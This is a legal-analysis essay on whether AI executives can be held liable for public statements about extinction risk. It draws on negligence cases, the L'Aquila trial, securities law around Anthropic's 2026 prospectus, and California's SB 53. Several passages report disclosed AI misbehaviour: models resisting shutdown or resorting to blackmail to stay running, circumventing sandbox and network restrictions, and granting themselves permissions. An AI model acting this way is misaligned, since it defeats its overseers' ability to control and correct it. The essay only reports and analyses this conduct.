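Negligence, unlike making a threat or raising a false alarm, doesn't require a guilty state of mind, so an executive who sincerely believes his estimate may still have been careless in forming or announcing it. Critics could call a warning careless because it is baseless or because it gives people nothing to act on. A US court would probably treat the first complaint as a question of negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information. For the second, the nearest law is manufacturers' duty to warn about their products.

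### Careless statements

Many state courts follow the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the law of civil wrongs. Section 311 covers careless statements that lead to physical harm, and section 552 covers those that lead to financial loss. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania made this distinction in 2024, when it applied section 311 to the claim of a man who said that a business's false information had put him in physical danger.

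The California Supreme Court case *Garcia v. Superior Court* (1990) shows how section 311 works. Grace Morales had left Napoleon Johnson, a convicted murderer on parole who had threatened to kill her. According to her children's lawsuit, his parole officer knew about the threats but told her, "He's not going to come looking for you." A week later Johnson kidnapped and shot her.

The court held that her children had to show four things:

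1. The officer had a duty to take care in what he told her.
2. He carelessly gave her false information.
3. She actually and reasonably relied on it.
4. Her reliance led to her death.

The officer had no general duty to volunteer information about Johnson. But once he chose to discuss the danger, he had to do so carefully, because Morales could reasonably think he had special knowledge. The children's claim was incomplete because it described Morales's fear of Johnson but did not allege that she believed the officer, and the court let them amend it.

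Someone suing Evan Hubinger could make a respectable argument that he owed his readers a duty of care. Given his job, readers may well assume he knows more than they do, and under section 311 it doesn't matter that he gave his estimate for free. But the parole officer was talking to one woman about a man who had threatened her, while Hubinger was addressing anyone who read his post.

A claimant would find it harder to show that Hubinger gave false information because, as in defamation, nobody can prove his estimate wrong. Justice Stanley Mosk, who dissented in Garcia because he thought the children had already alleged enough, noted that the officer had stated an unconditional fact and implied that he knew more than he said. Hubinger, by contrast, wrote "I personally think". If he had also hinted at alarming test results that didn't exist, a claimant could point to that hint as false information.

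Forecasts aren't exempt from the law of negligence. Mosk discussed Connelly v. State of California (1970), in which a marina owner telephoned the state's water department during heavy rain and received inaccurate forecasts of the river's height. He set his docks too low, the flood damaged them, and the court allowed his claim. The department had given him specific heights at his request, and they soon proved wrong. An estimate of extinction by 2036 isn't a specific forecast given to someone who asked for it, and it can't be proved wrong so quickly.

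### The sleepless reader and the saver

Suppose a reader of Hubinger's post can't sleep for months. Section 311 doesn't apply to him, because it covers physical harm caused when someone acts in reliance on false information, and he has only been frightened. Most states allow separate claims for carelessly caused distress in limited situations, such as when the claimant was in immediate physical danger or saw a close relative hurt.

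A reader who stopped taking his blood pressure tablets because of an extinction warning, and then had a stroke, would have suffered a kind of harm that negligence law covers. But he would struggle to show that his reliance on the warning was reasonable, because a 10% chance that everyone dies within ten years leaves a 90% chance that he will still need the tablets.

Suppose a woman of 35 stops paying $500 a month into her pension because she expects to be dead by 2036. Her loss is financial, so she would have to sue under section 552, which is narrower. It applies to people who supply false information in the course of their business, or in a transaction in which they have a financial interest, to guide others in business transactions. In *Allen v. Steele* (2011), the Colorado Supreme Court held that even a lawyer's advice at a first meeting about a possible lawsuit was not guidance in a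 business transaction. Hubinger's post has much less to do with a business transaction than that advice did.

The saver must also belong to a limited group that the speaker meant to guide, or that he knew someone else would pass the information to, according to the text quoted in *Badische Corp. v. Caylor*. The speaker needn't know her name, but the group has to be distinct from the much larger public that might come across the information, as the official comment in *Pahre v. Auditor of State* explains. A post on X about the fate of humanity has no such group. The California Supreme Court applied the rule to auditors, who know that strangers read their reports, and held them liable for careless statements only to their clients and to people who rely on a report in a transaction the auditor intended to influence.

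Someone under a public duty to give information can be liable beyond the limited group, to everyone the duty is meant to protect. An executive answering an interviewer has no such duty, but a law that required developers to publish risk estimates might create one, depending on whom it was meant to protect.

Gergen argues in *Negligent Misrepresentation as Contract* that invited reliance is the core of negligent misrepresentation claims, which makes them closer to broken promises than to accidents. This explains well why liability is limited. A surveyor who values a house for a buyer invites her to act on the figure, whereas Dario Amodei did not invite anyone to base financial decisions on his answer when he was asked on stage for his p(doom).

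Even if the saver got past those limits, she would have trouble with the rest of her claim. A 10% risk might justify saving a little less, but it hardly justifies saving nothing. She would also have to show that Hubinger persuaded her to stop saving, rather than Jacob Coxon or Geoffrey Hinton, who said similar things that week. Her loss is also only about $17,600, plus any tax relief or employer's contributions she missed. Ten years of payments would have grown to about $77,600 at a 5% annual return, but she kept the $60,000 that she didn't pay in.

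Chief Justice Malcolm Lucas, who agreed with the majority in Garcia, explained why courts require reasonable reliance. The listener is often better placed than the speaker to judge and avoid a risk, and without this requirement a speaker could owe sums "out of all proportion to his culpability for careless speech". Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people. If one in a thousand of them lost $17,600 and could recover it without showing reasonable reliance, he would owe about $1.8 billion.

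An opinion about the distant future, offered to everyone, therefore rarely supports a claim for negligent misrepresentation, even before a court considers the First Amendment. A stricter rule in section 310, quoted in *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District*, covers speakers who know they lack the knowledge they claim to have, but it also requires physical harm. Lila Ibrahim did not claim such knowledge, since she said that any figure from her would be a guess.

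A warning of a specific, immediate danger could be negligent. An executive might carelessly announce on local television that his company's system will release gas from a nearby chemical plant at midnight and that residents must drive away at once. If the warning is false and a driver dies in the rush to leave, her family could point to a specific statement, an instruction and an obvious reason to obey it.

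### What makes a warning adequate

The complaint that a warning was useless fits better under product liability law. Under section 2(c) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, reproduced by NYU Law (2014), a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting them makes it not reasonably safe. Even if a court treats an AI system as a product, Hubinger's estimate is mainly about systems that are not yet on sale. The duty to warn would fall on whoever eventually sold them.

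The tyre label at issue in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (Texas Supreme Court, 1998) is a good example of a thorough warning. It was printed in red and yellow, with a picture of a worker thrown into the air. It warned mechanics never to mount the 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, explained that the tyre could burst with enough force to kill, and listed precautions, including a safety cage and an extension hose. The label was on the tyre, where the person in danger was likely to see it.

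Hubinger's post named the harm and gave its rough probability and time frame, but didn't identify the system that would cause it or tell readers what to do. A mechanic who reads the label on a tyre can choose a different one, but an ordinary reader of Hubinger's post couldn't avoid extinction however the warning was worded.

That also makes causation difficult to prove. Someone who sues over a poor warning normally has to show that a better one would have prevented the injury. Many courts presume that people would have followed an adequate warning. ALFA International's *What is the “Heeding Presumption” in Products Liability Warnings Cases?* describes this as shifting the burden to the manufacturer. According to *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation*, sellers would have too little incentive to warn about risks that nobody can design away if courts didn't presume this. But the presumption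 helps claimants only if following the warning would have kept them safe.

Legislators can do more with a warning than ordinary readers can. Amodei's June 2026 call for compulsory outside testing was more useful to them than his 25% figure because it gave them a specific measure to consider. An AI company might compare warning legislators to the rule that lets a drug manufacturer warn the doctor instead of the patient. The comparison is weak because a doctor chooses a drug for a particular patient, who can refuse it, and legislators have made no such choice about superintelligence.

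### A warning is no substitute for a safer design

Roberto Martinez, the claimant in the tyre case, ignored every instruction on the label. He thought he had a 16-inch rim, because he had just taken a 16-inch tyre off it. The new tyre exploded and injured him. He and his family argued that Goodrich should have used a stronger wire in the bead, the edge that holds the tyre to the rim. They didn't claim that the warning was inadequate.

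Competitors had adopted the stronger design by the early 1980s, and Goodrich adopted it for other tyres in 1991, a year after making the one that injured Martinez. The jury put all the blame on Goodrich and awarded $5.5 million in compensation, before deductions for a settlement with other companies, and $11.5 million in punitive damages. An appeal court struck out the punitive damages because it found no evidence of gross negligence. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the compensation, even though Martinez could have avoided the accident by following the label.

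The court relied on comment l to section 2 of the Restatement (Third). If a manufacturer can reasonably design a risk out of a product, a warning that leaves much of the risk in place is not enough. Some users never see a warning, and others are distracted or have little reason to follow it. The drafters gave the example of a worker who loses his balance on a moving garbage truck and loses a foot in the machinery, despite a warning in large red letters to keep his hands and feet away. Even if he had read the warning and agreed with it, he needed a guard over the blade.

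Warnings still matter, because a jury can weigh them along with the cost of a safer design and the usefulness of the product. *In Compliance Magazine* says a manufacturer should first eliminate a foreseeable danger or reduce it as far as is reasonable, then warn about what remains. An AI company that announces a 10% risk of extinction and sells the system anyway has given a warning, but this doesn't show that it first reduced the danger as far as was reasonable.

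The rule also protects manufacturers. Under the Texas Supreme Court's decision in *Genie Industries, Inc. v. Matak*, a manufacturer is liable for a design defect only if a safer alternative design exists and the product's risks outweigh its usefulness. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan to align superintelligence could therefore help the company. Its lawyers could argue that if nobody knows how to make such a system safe, there is no safer design the company could have used.

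A claimant would reply that a less capable system, or one that can't act without human approval, is a safer design. The company would call that a different product. The Restatement (Third) suggests that a claimant could avoid this dispute if a product is so dangerous and of so little use that nobody should sell it, but its examples are things like exploding cigars. A system that might cure diseases would be hard to put in that category.

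### People who never accepted the risk

A warning protects a manufacturer best when the person who reads it can refuse the product. Under a defence called assumption of risk, someone who understands a danger and freely accepts it may lose the right to sue. A skydiver can't sue just because skydiving is dangerous, but she can if the company packed her parachute badly. *Danger Is My Business* (Ausness, 2014) bases much of the case for letting people buy risky products on personal autonomy and consumer choice.

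Suppose a company warns its customers that an AI agent may delete their files. A business that uses the agent anyway has accepted that risk, probably in return for cheaper work. Now suppose the warning is that the agent may kill everyone. The owner of the business can accept that risk personally, but not on behalf of a farmer in Kenya who has never used AI. The farmer may have read the same warning, but that doesn't mean he agreed to the risk, and he has no way to refuse it.

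A warning to the farmer, however clear, therefore gives the developer almost no defence. If the farmer sues the developer for negligence in building the system, the warning may even help the farmer, because it shows that the developer foresaw the harm.

### L'Aquila

In the best-known prosecution of experts over public statements about a danger, the experts were accused of reassuring people. Small earthquakes began shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila in October 2008, and by March 2009 there were more than 100 in a month. Giampaolo Giuliani, an amateur seismologist, was alarming residents with predictions based on radon gas, a method that mainstream scientists didn't accept. On 30 March the regional civil protection agency said it expected no more shocks, but a stronger one, of magnitude 4.1, struck that afternoon.

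Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's national Civil Protection Department, then telephoned a regional councillor, Daniela Stati. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) translates the call from the trial documents. Bertolaso told her that sending the country's best seismologists to L'Aquila was "more of a media move", because "we want to reassure and calm people". He had already decided what they would say, including that frequent small tremors release energy and so prevent a big one.

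The experts met for an hour on the evening of 31 March. They agreed that nobody can predict earthquakes and that stronger tremors were unlikely. Franco Barberi, who chaired the meeting, also said that a big earthquake would come sooner or later and that the only defence was stronger buildings. Stati thanked them for statements that would allow her to reassure the public.

The public heard a less careful message. Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, had recorded a television interview before the meeting, and the station broadcast it afterwards. He said that "the scientific community tells me there is no danger" because the tremors were discharging energy, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. He also agreed that people should drink a glass of local wine rather than worry.

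At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors argued that 29 of them would have gone outdoors after the earlier shocks, as they normally did, if the officials and experts hadn't reassured them. On 22 October 2012, Judge Marco Billi convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers, and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had sought. *Victims of the earthquake v. Barberi et al* makes clear that the offence was negligent homicide, so the prosecutors didn't have to prove that the seven meant to deceive anyone.

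Billi convicted them for assessing the risk superficially, without considering the city's weak buildings, and for giving the public "incomplete, inaccurate and contradictory information", not for failing to predict the earthquake. According to Blitz Quotidiano, he described the reassurance as the effect of their conduct rather than the conduct itself.

The court also had to connect words spoken on 31 March with decisions that families made on the night of 5 April. Italian lawyers call this link psychic causation, and Galluccio (2014), in *Terremoto dell'Aquila e responsabilità penale*, stresses that it can only be proved with circumstantial evidence. According to Crispi (2018), in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, Billi relied on a social science theory of how communities form shared beliefs, while the appeal judges relied on common experience of how people behave.

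On 10 November 2014 the appeal court cleared the six experts, holding that their analysis was scientifically correct and that only the Civil Protection Department was responsible for what the public was told. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for 13 of the 29 deaths but reduced his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, confirmed both results on 20 November 2015, as Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports. In September 2016 a judge acquitted Bertolaso in a separate trial, according to AGI (2016).

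Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey thought the appeal result was appropriate but didn't think it vindicated the experts' methods. "We need to take responsibility for how the information is communicated," she told Physics World (*L'Aquila verdict quashed*). Scientists at an AI company could have the same problem if they give a guarded estimate in a meeting and an executive then says on television that there is "no danger".

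De Bernardinis's conviction is relevant to people who reassure the public rather than those who alarm it. A family that stays indoors because an official says there is no danger gives up a precaution that might have saved them, while a family that sleeps in the car because of a false alarm mostly loses a night's sleep. Garcia also involved reassurance, since the parole officer told a frightened woman that she had nothing to worry about. The closest AI equivalent would be an official who told a town that scientists had found a particular system safe when they hadn't said so. Jensen Huang's 0% is a much weaker parallel, because it's hard to name a precaution that anyone gave up after hearing it.

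The case is not a precedent in the United States, and De Bernardinis was a public official with legal duties that an AI executive doesn't have. Residents of L'Aquila could also go outside, and Italian civil courts held it against some victims that they had stayed in. In 2022 a judge attributed about 30% of the blame for deaths in one collapsed building to the victims, whom she called incautious for staying there to sleep after two shocks that night (L'Indipendente, 2022). In 2024 an appeal court refused any compensation to the families of seven students who had died in another building, according to L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* (2024). These rulings are hard to reconcile with De Bernardinis's conviction for encouraging people to stay indoors. No court could blame the victims of extinction for staying where they were, because they would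 have had nowhere safer to go.

Prosecutors did investigate one person, Giuliani, for alarming the public. He was accused of announcing, a week before the L'Aquila earthquake, that one would strike Sulmona, another town in the region. He denied it. His lawyer told Blitz Quotidiano that a judge closed the case at the prosecutor's request because the offence applied only if the danger didn't exist, and the radon readings and tremors meant that nobody could say there was no danger of an earthquake. Giuliani did not have to show that his method worked or that his prediction was right. If a court applied the same test to Hubinger, a prosecutor would have to show that AI poses no danger of extinction.

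## Statements to investors, customers and regulators

Someone who buys newly issued shares has a much stronger legal claim to accurate information than someone who reads an extinction warning on X, whose claim is weak. A company that sells shares to the US public must describe the risks to its business, and buyers can sue if the description is false or misleading. Anthropic published such a description about seven weeks after Evan Hubinger's post.

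### What Anthropic told investors

The description is in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Most of a registration statement is the prospectus, the part written for investors.

Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without enough safeguards and oversight. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report, the company was particularly concerned about misuse, replication, weaponisation and a high degree of autonomy. "Existential" covers more than extinction, and a reader could take the sentence to be about badly made AI in general. But in a September draft of the prospectus, Anthropic also admitted that its own development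 of highly advanced models "could further increase the risk that our models cause harm", according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026).

Risk factors, the dangers that a company must disclose when it sells securities, fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing. SpaceX used 38 pages for its offering earlier in the year. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes risks including models that resist being shut down or resort to blackmail to stay in operation. Anthropic also said that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". The length shows caution more than candour, because listing a risk gives a company legal protection and adding another page does it very little harm.

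In the October filing, Anthropic also warned that the losses from a catastrophic AI incident might be more than any single insurer, or perhaps even the whole industry, could cover. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that the company disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit.

The prospectus almost certainly gives no probability of extinction. None of the main press accounts mentions one, and reporters who had just covered Hubinger's 10% would hardly have missed it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Leaving out a number is normal, though. SEC rules call for the material factors that make an investment risky, and companies almost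 always describe them in words.

It would be useful to know whether Anthropic wrote the existential warning before or after the September publicity. The company submitted its first confidential draft on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026), and Reuters saw the warning in a draft in late September. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) compares the first draft with later versions, looking for changes that the SEC may have prompted. A claimant's lawyers could make the same comparison for the sentence on existential risk. An amendment in November added material on AI safety, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

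The warnings didn't deter investors. On 10 November Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It sold 980 million shares above that range, at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). The sale raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record. Trading began on 19 November. The shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

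### Liability for the registration statement

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets a buyer sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact when it took effect. She can also sue if the registration statement left out a material fact that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled by the rest. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

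The company is liable even if it was honest and careful. Its directors, the officers who signed the document and the banks that sold the shares can avoid liability by showing that they investigated properly and had good reason to believe what it said. The buyer doesn't usually have to prove that she read the document. Section 11 is therefore much harsher than the law of negligent misrepresentation, which would have required the woman who stopped paying into her pension to prove that she relied on what Hubinger wrote.

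If the price fell to $60 and she sued, she could claim up to $23 for each share bought at the offer price of $83. A buyer who paid $111.50 on the first morning would have lost $51.50 a share but could also claim only up to $23, because the legal calculation starts from the offer price. If all 980 million shares qualified, the total would be about $22.5 billion. Anthropic could reduce that total by proving that something else, such as a general fall in technology shares, had pushed the price down. While the shares trade above $83, buyers in the offering have no loss to claim.

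So any lawsuit is likely to follow an ordinary fall in the share price, caused by something such as a serious accident or a strict new law. The claimants would then search the prospectus for sentences that made such an event seem less likely than Anthropic knew it was.

Section 11 covers only the registration statement, so investors suing over something Dario Amodei said on a stage would mainly use Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against fraud in buying and selling securities. They would have to prove that he knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. They would also have to prove that they relied on the statement, although courts presume reliance on public statements about widely traded shares.

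### When an opinion misleads

A sentence such as "we believe our safeguards are adequate" is an opinion, which can be wrong without being a lie. The Supreme Court addressed such statements in Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug companies were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug companies, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued it.

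The lower court had allowed the claim because the opinion was allegedly wrong. The Supreme Court disagreed and sent the case back, holding that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because events disprove it. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion left investors three ways to win:

1. The company didn't hold the opinion it stated.
2. The opinion contained a false fact. "Our televisions have the best picture because we use a patented technology our competitors lack" is false if the competitors have the technology too.
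3. The company left out facts about the basis for its opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from it. If a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, an investor will assume that it has asked a lawyer, or at least hasn't just heard from the government that the conduct is illegal.

Kagan limited the third rule with an example in which one junior lawyer doubts that a practice is legal but six senior colleagues approve it. The company doesn't mislead investors by omitting the junior lawyer's doubts, even if he later proves right, because people know that opinions involve weighing conflicting evidence. Hubinger, by contrast, leads the team that works on the problem, and his colleague Samuel Marks says that concern generally rises with seniority. If Marks is right, a company that stated a reassuring view and omitted the worried one would, unlike the company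 in Kagan's example, be leaving out the view more common among its senior staff.

### Saying 25% on stage and nothing in the prospectus

An investor might argue that Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", then signed a prospectus that said only that they "could". In Basic v. Levinson (1988), the Supreme Court held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on its probability and size. It is hard to think of a larger event, so that reasoning suggests an investor should know the chief executive's own estimate of its probability.

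The claim would probably still fail. Under section 11, the investor has to show that leaving out the 25% estimate made a statement in the registration statement misleading, or that a rule required Anthropic to include it. No rule requires a company to disclose its chief executive's p(doom). The statement that "AI could pose existential risks" isn't misleading either, because "could" is true when he puts the chance of disaster at 25%, and the surrounding 93 pages hardly suggest that he considers the danger remote. Rule 10b-5 is no easier to satisfy, since the Supreme Court held in Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners (2024) that silence alone doesn't violate it, and the omission has to turn something the company did say into a half-truth.

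Anthropic can also argue in its defence that investors already knew about the estimates. Amodei gave his in public, and a month before the public filing, Reuters reported Hubinger's figure alongside the prospectus's warning. An individual buyer's section 11 claim fails if the company proves that she knew about the omission when she bought.

The result would be different if the prospectus had said, "We believe the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is remote." If Amodei still thought there was a 25% chance of disaster, and meant an existential one, the company would not have held the belief it stated, and a claimant could use Omnicare's first rule. He might reply that by "really badly" he meant mass unemployment or a wave of cyberattacks, and the vagueness that makes his estimate nearly useless as a forecast would support that defense.

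Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet to align superintelligence would be more useful to investors than his percentage. Anthropic told investors that progress might outpace its ability to make new models safe, which is consistent with what he wrote. If the prospectus had instead claimed that the company was on course to keep a superintelligence under control, his admission would have directly contradicted it, and Omnicare's third rule would have applied.

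The State of AI pointed out in September that Anthropic would soon have to give its view of the risks in a document that its officers sign and its banks stand behind. That gave the company's lawyers a good reason to describe the risks in the prospectus at least as pessimistically as the staff do. Mowshowitz thinks they fell short, because the filing treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and seems written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. A claimant would quote him, but tone is a weak basis for a lawsuit when the document also warns explicitly of existential risk.

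Exaggerating the danger carries some legal risk, though less than hiding it. Suppose an executive announces a 50% chance of catastrophe that he doesn't believe, the share price drops by a fifth, and a pension fund sells. Rule 10b-5 protects sellers as well as buyers, and the claimants in Basic had sold too cheaply after a company falsely denied that it was discussing a merger. The fund would have to prove that the executive's real estimate was much lower. If he was honestly mistaken, he could defend himself by showing that he believed what he said.

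### Forecasts, and dangers that have already arrived

Since 1995, US law has had a safe harbour for forward-looking statements such as sales forecasts and business plans. Private investors usually can't hold a listed company liable for a forecast if the company gave meaningful warnings with it, or if they can't prove the company knew it was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings, a company's first sale of shares to the public, so Anthropic couldn't rely on this protection for its prospectus. It can still use an older, judge-made doctrine under which specific warnings can stop a forecast from being misleading. That gives a company going public another reason to describe its risks at length.

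On the first day of trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and take as long as it needed to be confident that they were safe. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." In the draft that Reuters saw, Anthropic had told investors that revenue depends on new models and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. Mowshowitz reads the public filing to mean that the company won't slow down alone.

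The promise and the prospectus can both be true if Anthropic expects its safety work to keep up with its releases. If it doesn't, and internal papers show that nobody intended to delay a release for safety, the promise was false when Amodei made it. The registration statement had already taken effect by then, so a claimant would have to sue under Rule 10b-5. A court might dismiss the promise as too general for any investor to rely on, as courts often do with corporate statements about integrity and values.

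A warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that others could misuse its users' data and that this could hurt its business. Investors sued, alleging that the company already knew the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused the data. In 2023 the federal appeals court for the western states let their fraud claim continue. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision but dismissed the case in November 2024 without deciding it. The appeals court's ruling therefore still applies to federal courts in California, where Anthropic is based.

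Extinction hasn't happened, so a company can't mislead investors by describing it as something that only might happen. A company could make that mistake about the smaller incidents that lead people to fear extinction. Anthropic seems to have recognized this, at least in part. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* quotes its disclosure that models have already been observed "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions" and granting themselves permissions. Reuters' quotations from the September draft, however, describe what models "could" do, including behaviour "resembling blackmail", which Anthropic's own experiments had already produced in simulations. Those experiments were public, so few investors could say that the word "could" deceived them. An unpublished incident of the same kind would be a much bigger problem for the company.

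The same reasoning applies to misuse. According to Boston 25 News, Anthropic disclosed in September that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons. A prospectus that treated such attempts as hypothetical would have been misleading. If Anthropic knew of an attack it had failed to block, investors could fairly expect it to tell them that some attempts had succeeded.

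### Talking before the shares are on sale

Securities law also restricts what a company may say before it sells shares, even if the statements are true. Until a company has publicly filed its registration statement, it may not offer the shares to the general public. After that, it may make written offers only through a prospectus or other documents that meet the SEC's rules. The SEC interprets "offer" to include publicity that stirs up interest in the shares without mentioning them. These restrictions explain the stiff wording of Anthropic's June and October announcements, each of which says that it is not an offer. The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO* links that wording to the restrictions.

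A breach can delay the sale, and buyers may get a right to return their shares for a refund. In 2004 the software company Salesforce postponed its offering after The New York Times published a profile of its chief executive. The same year, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders just before the company's offering. Google responded by adding the whole interview to its prospectus, which made the company liable under section 11 for anything misleading the founders had said in it.

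Hubinger posted 47 days before the public filing. A confidential draft doesn't count as a filing for this purpose, so Anthropic was still in the strictest period. It still has three good arguments. Hubinger didn't mention the shares, and he was giving a personal view rather than speaking for the company. An SEC rule also generally protects statements that a company makes more than 30 days before filing, if they don't refer to the offering and the company takes reasonable steps to stop them spreading during those last 30 days. That last condition would be hard to meet for a post that had spread worldwide, so the other two arguments matter more.

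His post would also look like promotion only to someone who accepts the charge that warnings of extinction raise the share price. Amodei's essay of 12 September, which called for slower progress, is slightly easier to challenge, because a chief executive is much more likely to be speaking for his company. But a call to slow down the business is no more obviously promotional than the post.

In practice, this affects what employees say next. During an offering, lawyers usually tell staff to say nothing in public that isn't in the prospectus. A researcher who thinks the chance of extinction is above 10% may then keep quiet until the shares are trading, although investors would most like to hear from him before then. Jacob Coxon had already left the company, so its instructions no longer applied to him, though he may still have owed it a duty of confidentiality.

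### California's rule on catastrophic risk

The laws discussed so far protect investors. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to statements made to anyone. It took effect in January 2026 and, as enacted, forbids a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how the developer manages that risk.

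SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes.

Catastrophic risk has a narrower meaning in SB 53 than in most conversations about p(doom). It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things:

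- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A machine uprising that killed everyone would easily qualify, but a slow loss of human control over decades might not, since it would involve no single incident. Hubinger's estimate is also mainly about future systems, so a court could decide that it isn't about Anthropic's models and therefore falls outside the phrase "its frontier models."

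The ban exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so a sincere estimate with no reasonable basis would not qualify. Hubinger would probably meet both conditions, because he believes his estimate, knows the field and gave a number within the range that many AI researchers give. The state would first have to show that his statement was false or misleading, and nobody can show that about a sincere estimate of 10%.

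A false reassurance would be much easier to prosecute. Suppose a developer announces, "Our models cannot evade our control," a week after a model bypassed its network restrictions in an internal test. The statement concerns an existing model and one of the listed dangers, and the test results contradict it. The company could hardly call the statement reasonable unless the people who approved it had been wrongly told that the model stayed within its restrictions.

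SB 53 probably doesn't cover Jensen Huang's claim that the chance of extinction is 0%. He made it as Nvidia's chief executive, but he was talking about AI in general. The law would apply only if Nvidia had itself trained a large enough model and a court took his words to be about that model.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, and it bans false or misleading claims about whether they follow it. An inconsistency between the framework and what staff say could therefore become a violation. If the framework states that a named safeguard protects every model, but a staff member posts that the company switched it off for months, the Attorney General can compare the two statements and check whether the safeguard was off. An executive's percentage estimate of extinction risk can't be checked in this way.

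Only the California Attorney General can sue for the penalty under SB 53, which applies to large developers and can reach $1 million per violation. Members of the public can't sue under the law, even if a statement misled them. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Repeated statements might count as separate violations, but a finding that a company had lied about catastrophic risk would probably cost it more in lost business than in fines.

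### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it can't apply to anything executives said in 2026. The version legislators passed in 2025 had a narrower ban than California's. It prohibited large developers from making knowingly false or materially misleading statements in, or about, the documents the act required them to produce. The ban would have covered an interview only if the executive was talking about one of those documents.

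Legislators rewrote New York's RAISE Act in early 2026 to bring it much closer to California's SB 53, and it now appears to include a similar ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's Attorney General enforces the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If the bans match, a developer that gave a calm account of the risk in New York and an alarming one in California might have to explain the difference to both states' attorneys general.

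### Reassuring customers

The Federal Trade Commission Act protects customers by banning deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the act and considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. States have similar laws, and in California a customer who lost money because of a misleading claim can also sue.

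Suppose a company advertises an AI agent to hospitals as "safe to leave unsupervised" while its chief executive tells Congress that the agent may ignore its instructions. Hospital managers may never have seen the testimony, and under deceptive-practice law a company usually can't correct a misleading advertisement with a warning elsewhere. The testimony would also show that the company knew of the risk when it ran the advertisement.

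A company's statements to different audiences conflict only if they concern the same thing, and often they don't. A company can honestly tell customers that today's Claude is safe for drafting contracts and tell legislators that a future superintelligence might kill everyone. A regulator who quoted Hubinger's 10% estimate against an advertisement for a current product would be comparing claims about different systems.

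The prospectus also contains admissions that are more directly about the product customers buy. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the effects of regular use on mental health and cognitive development "are not yet fully understood", and that minors may be more susceptible to harmful content. It also warned that it might discover some of a model's abilities only after releasing it. If Anthropic told parents that experts had shown Claude to be harmless to teenagers, these admissions would contradict that claim much more directly than any estimate of extinction would.

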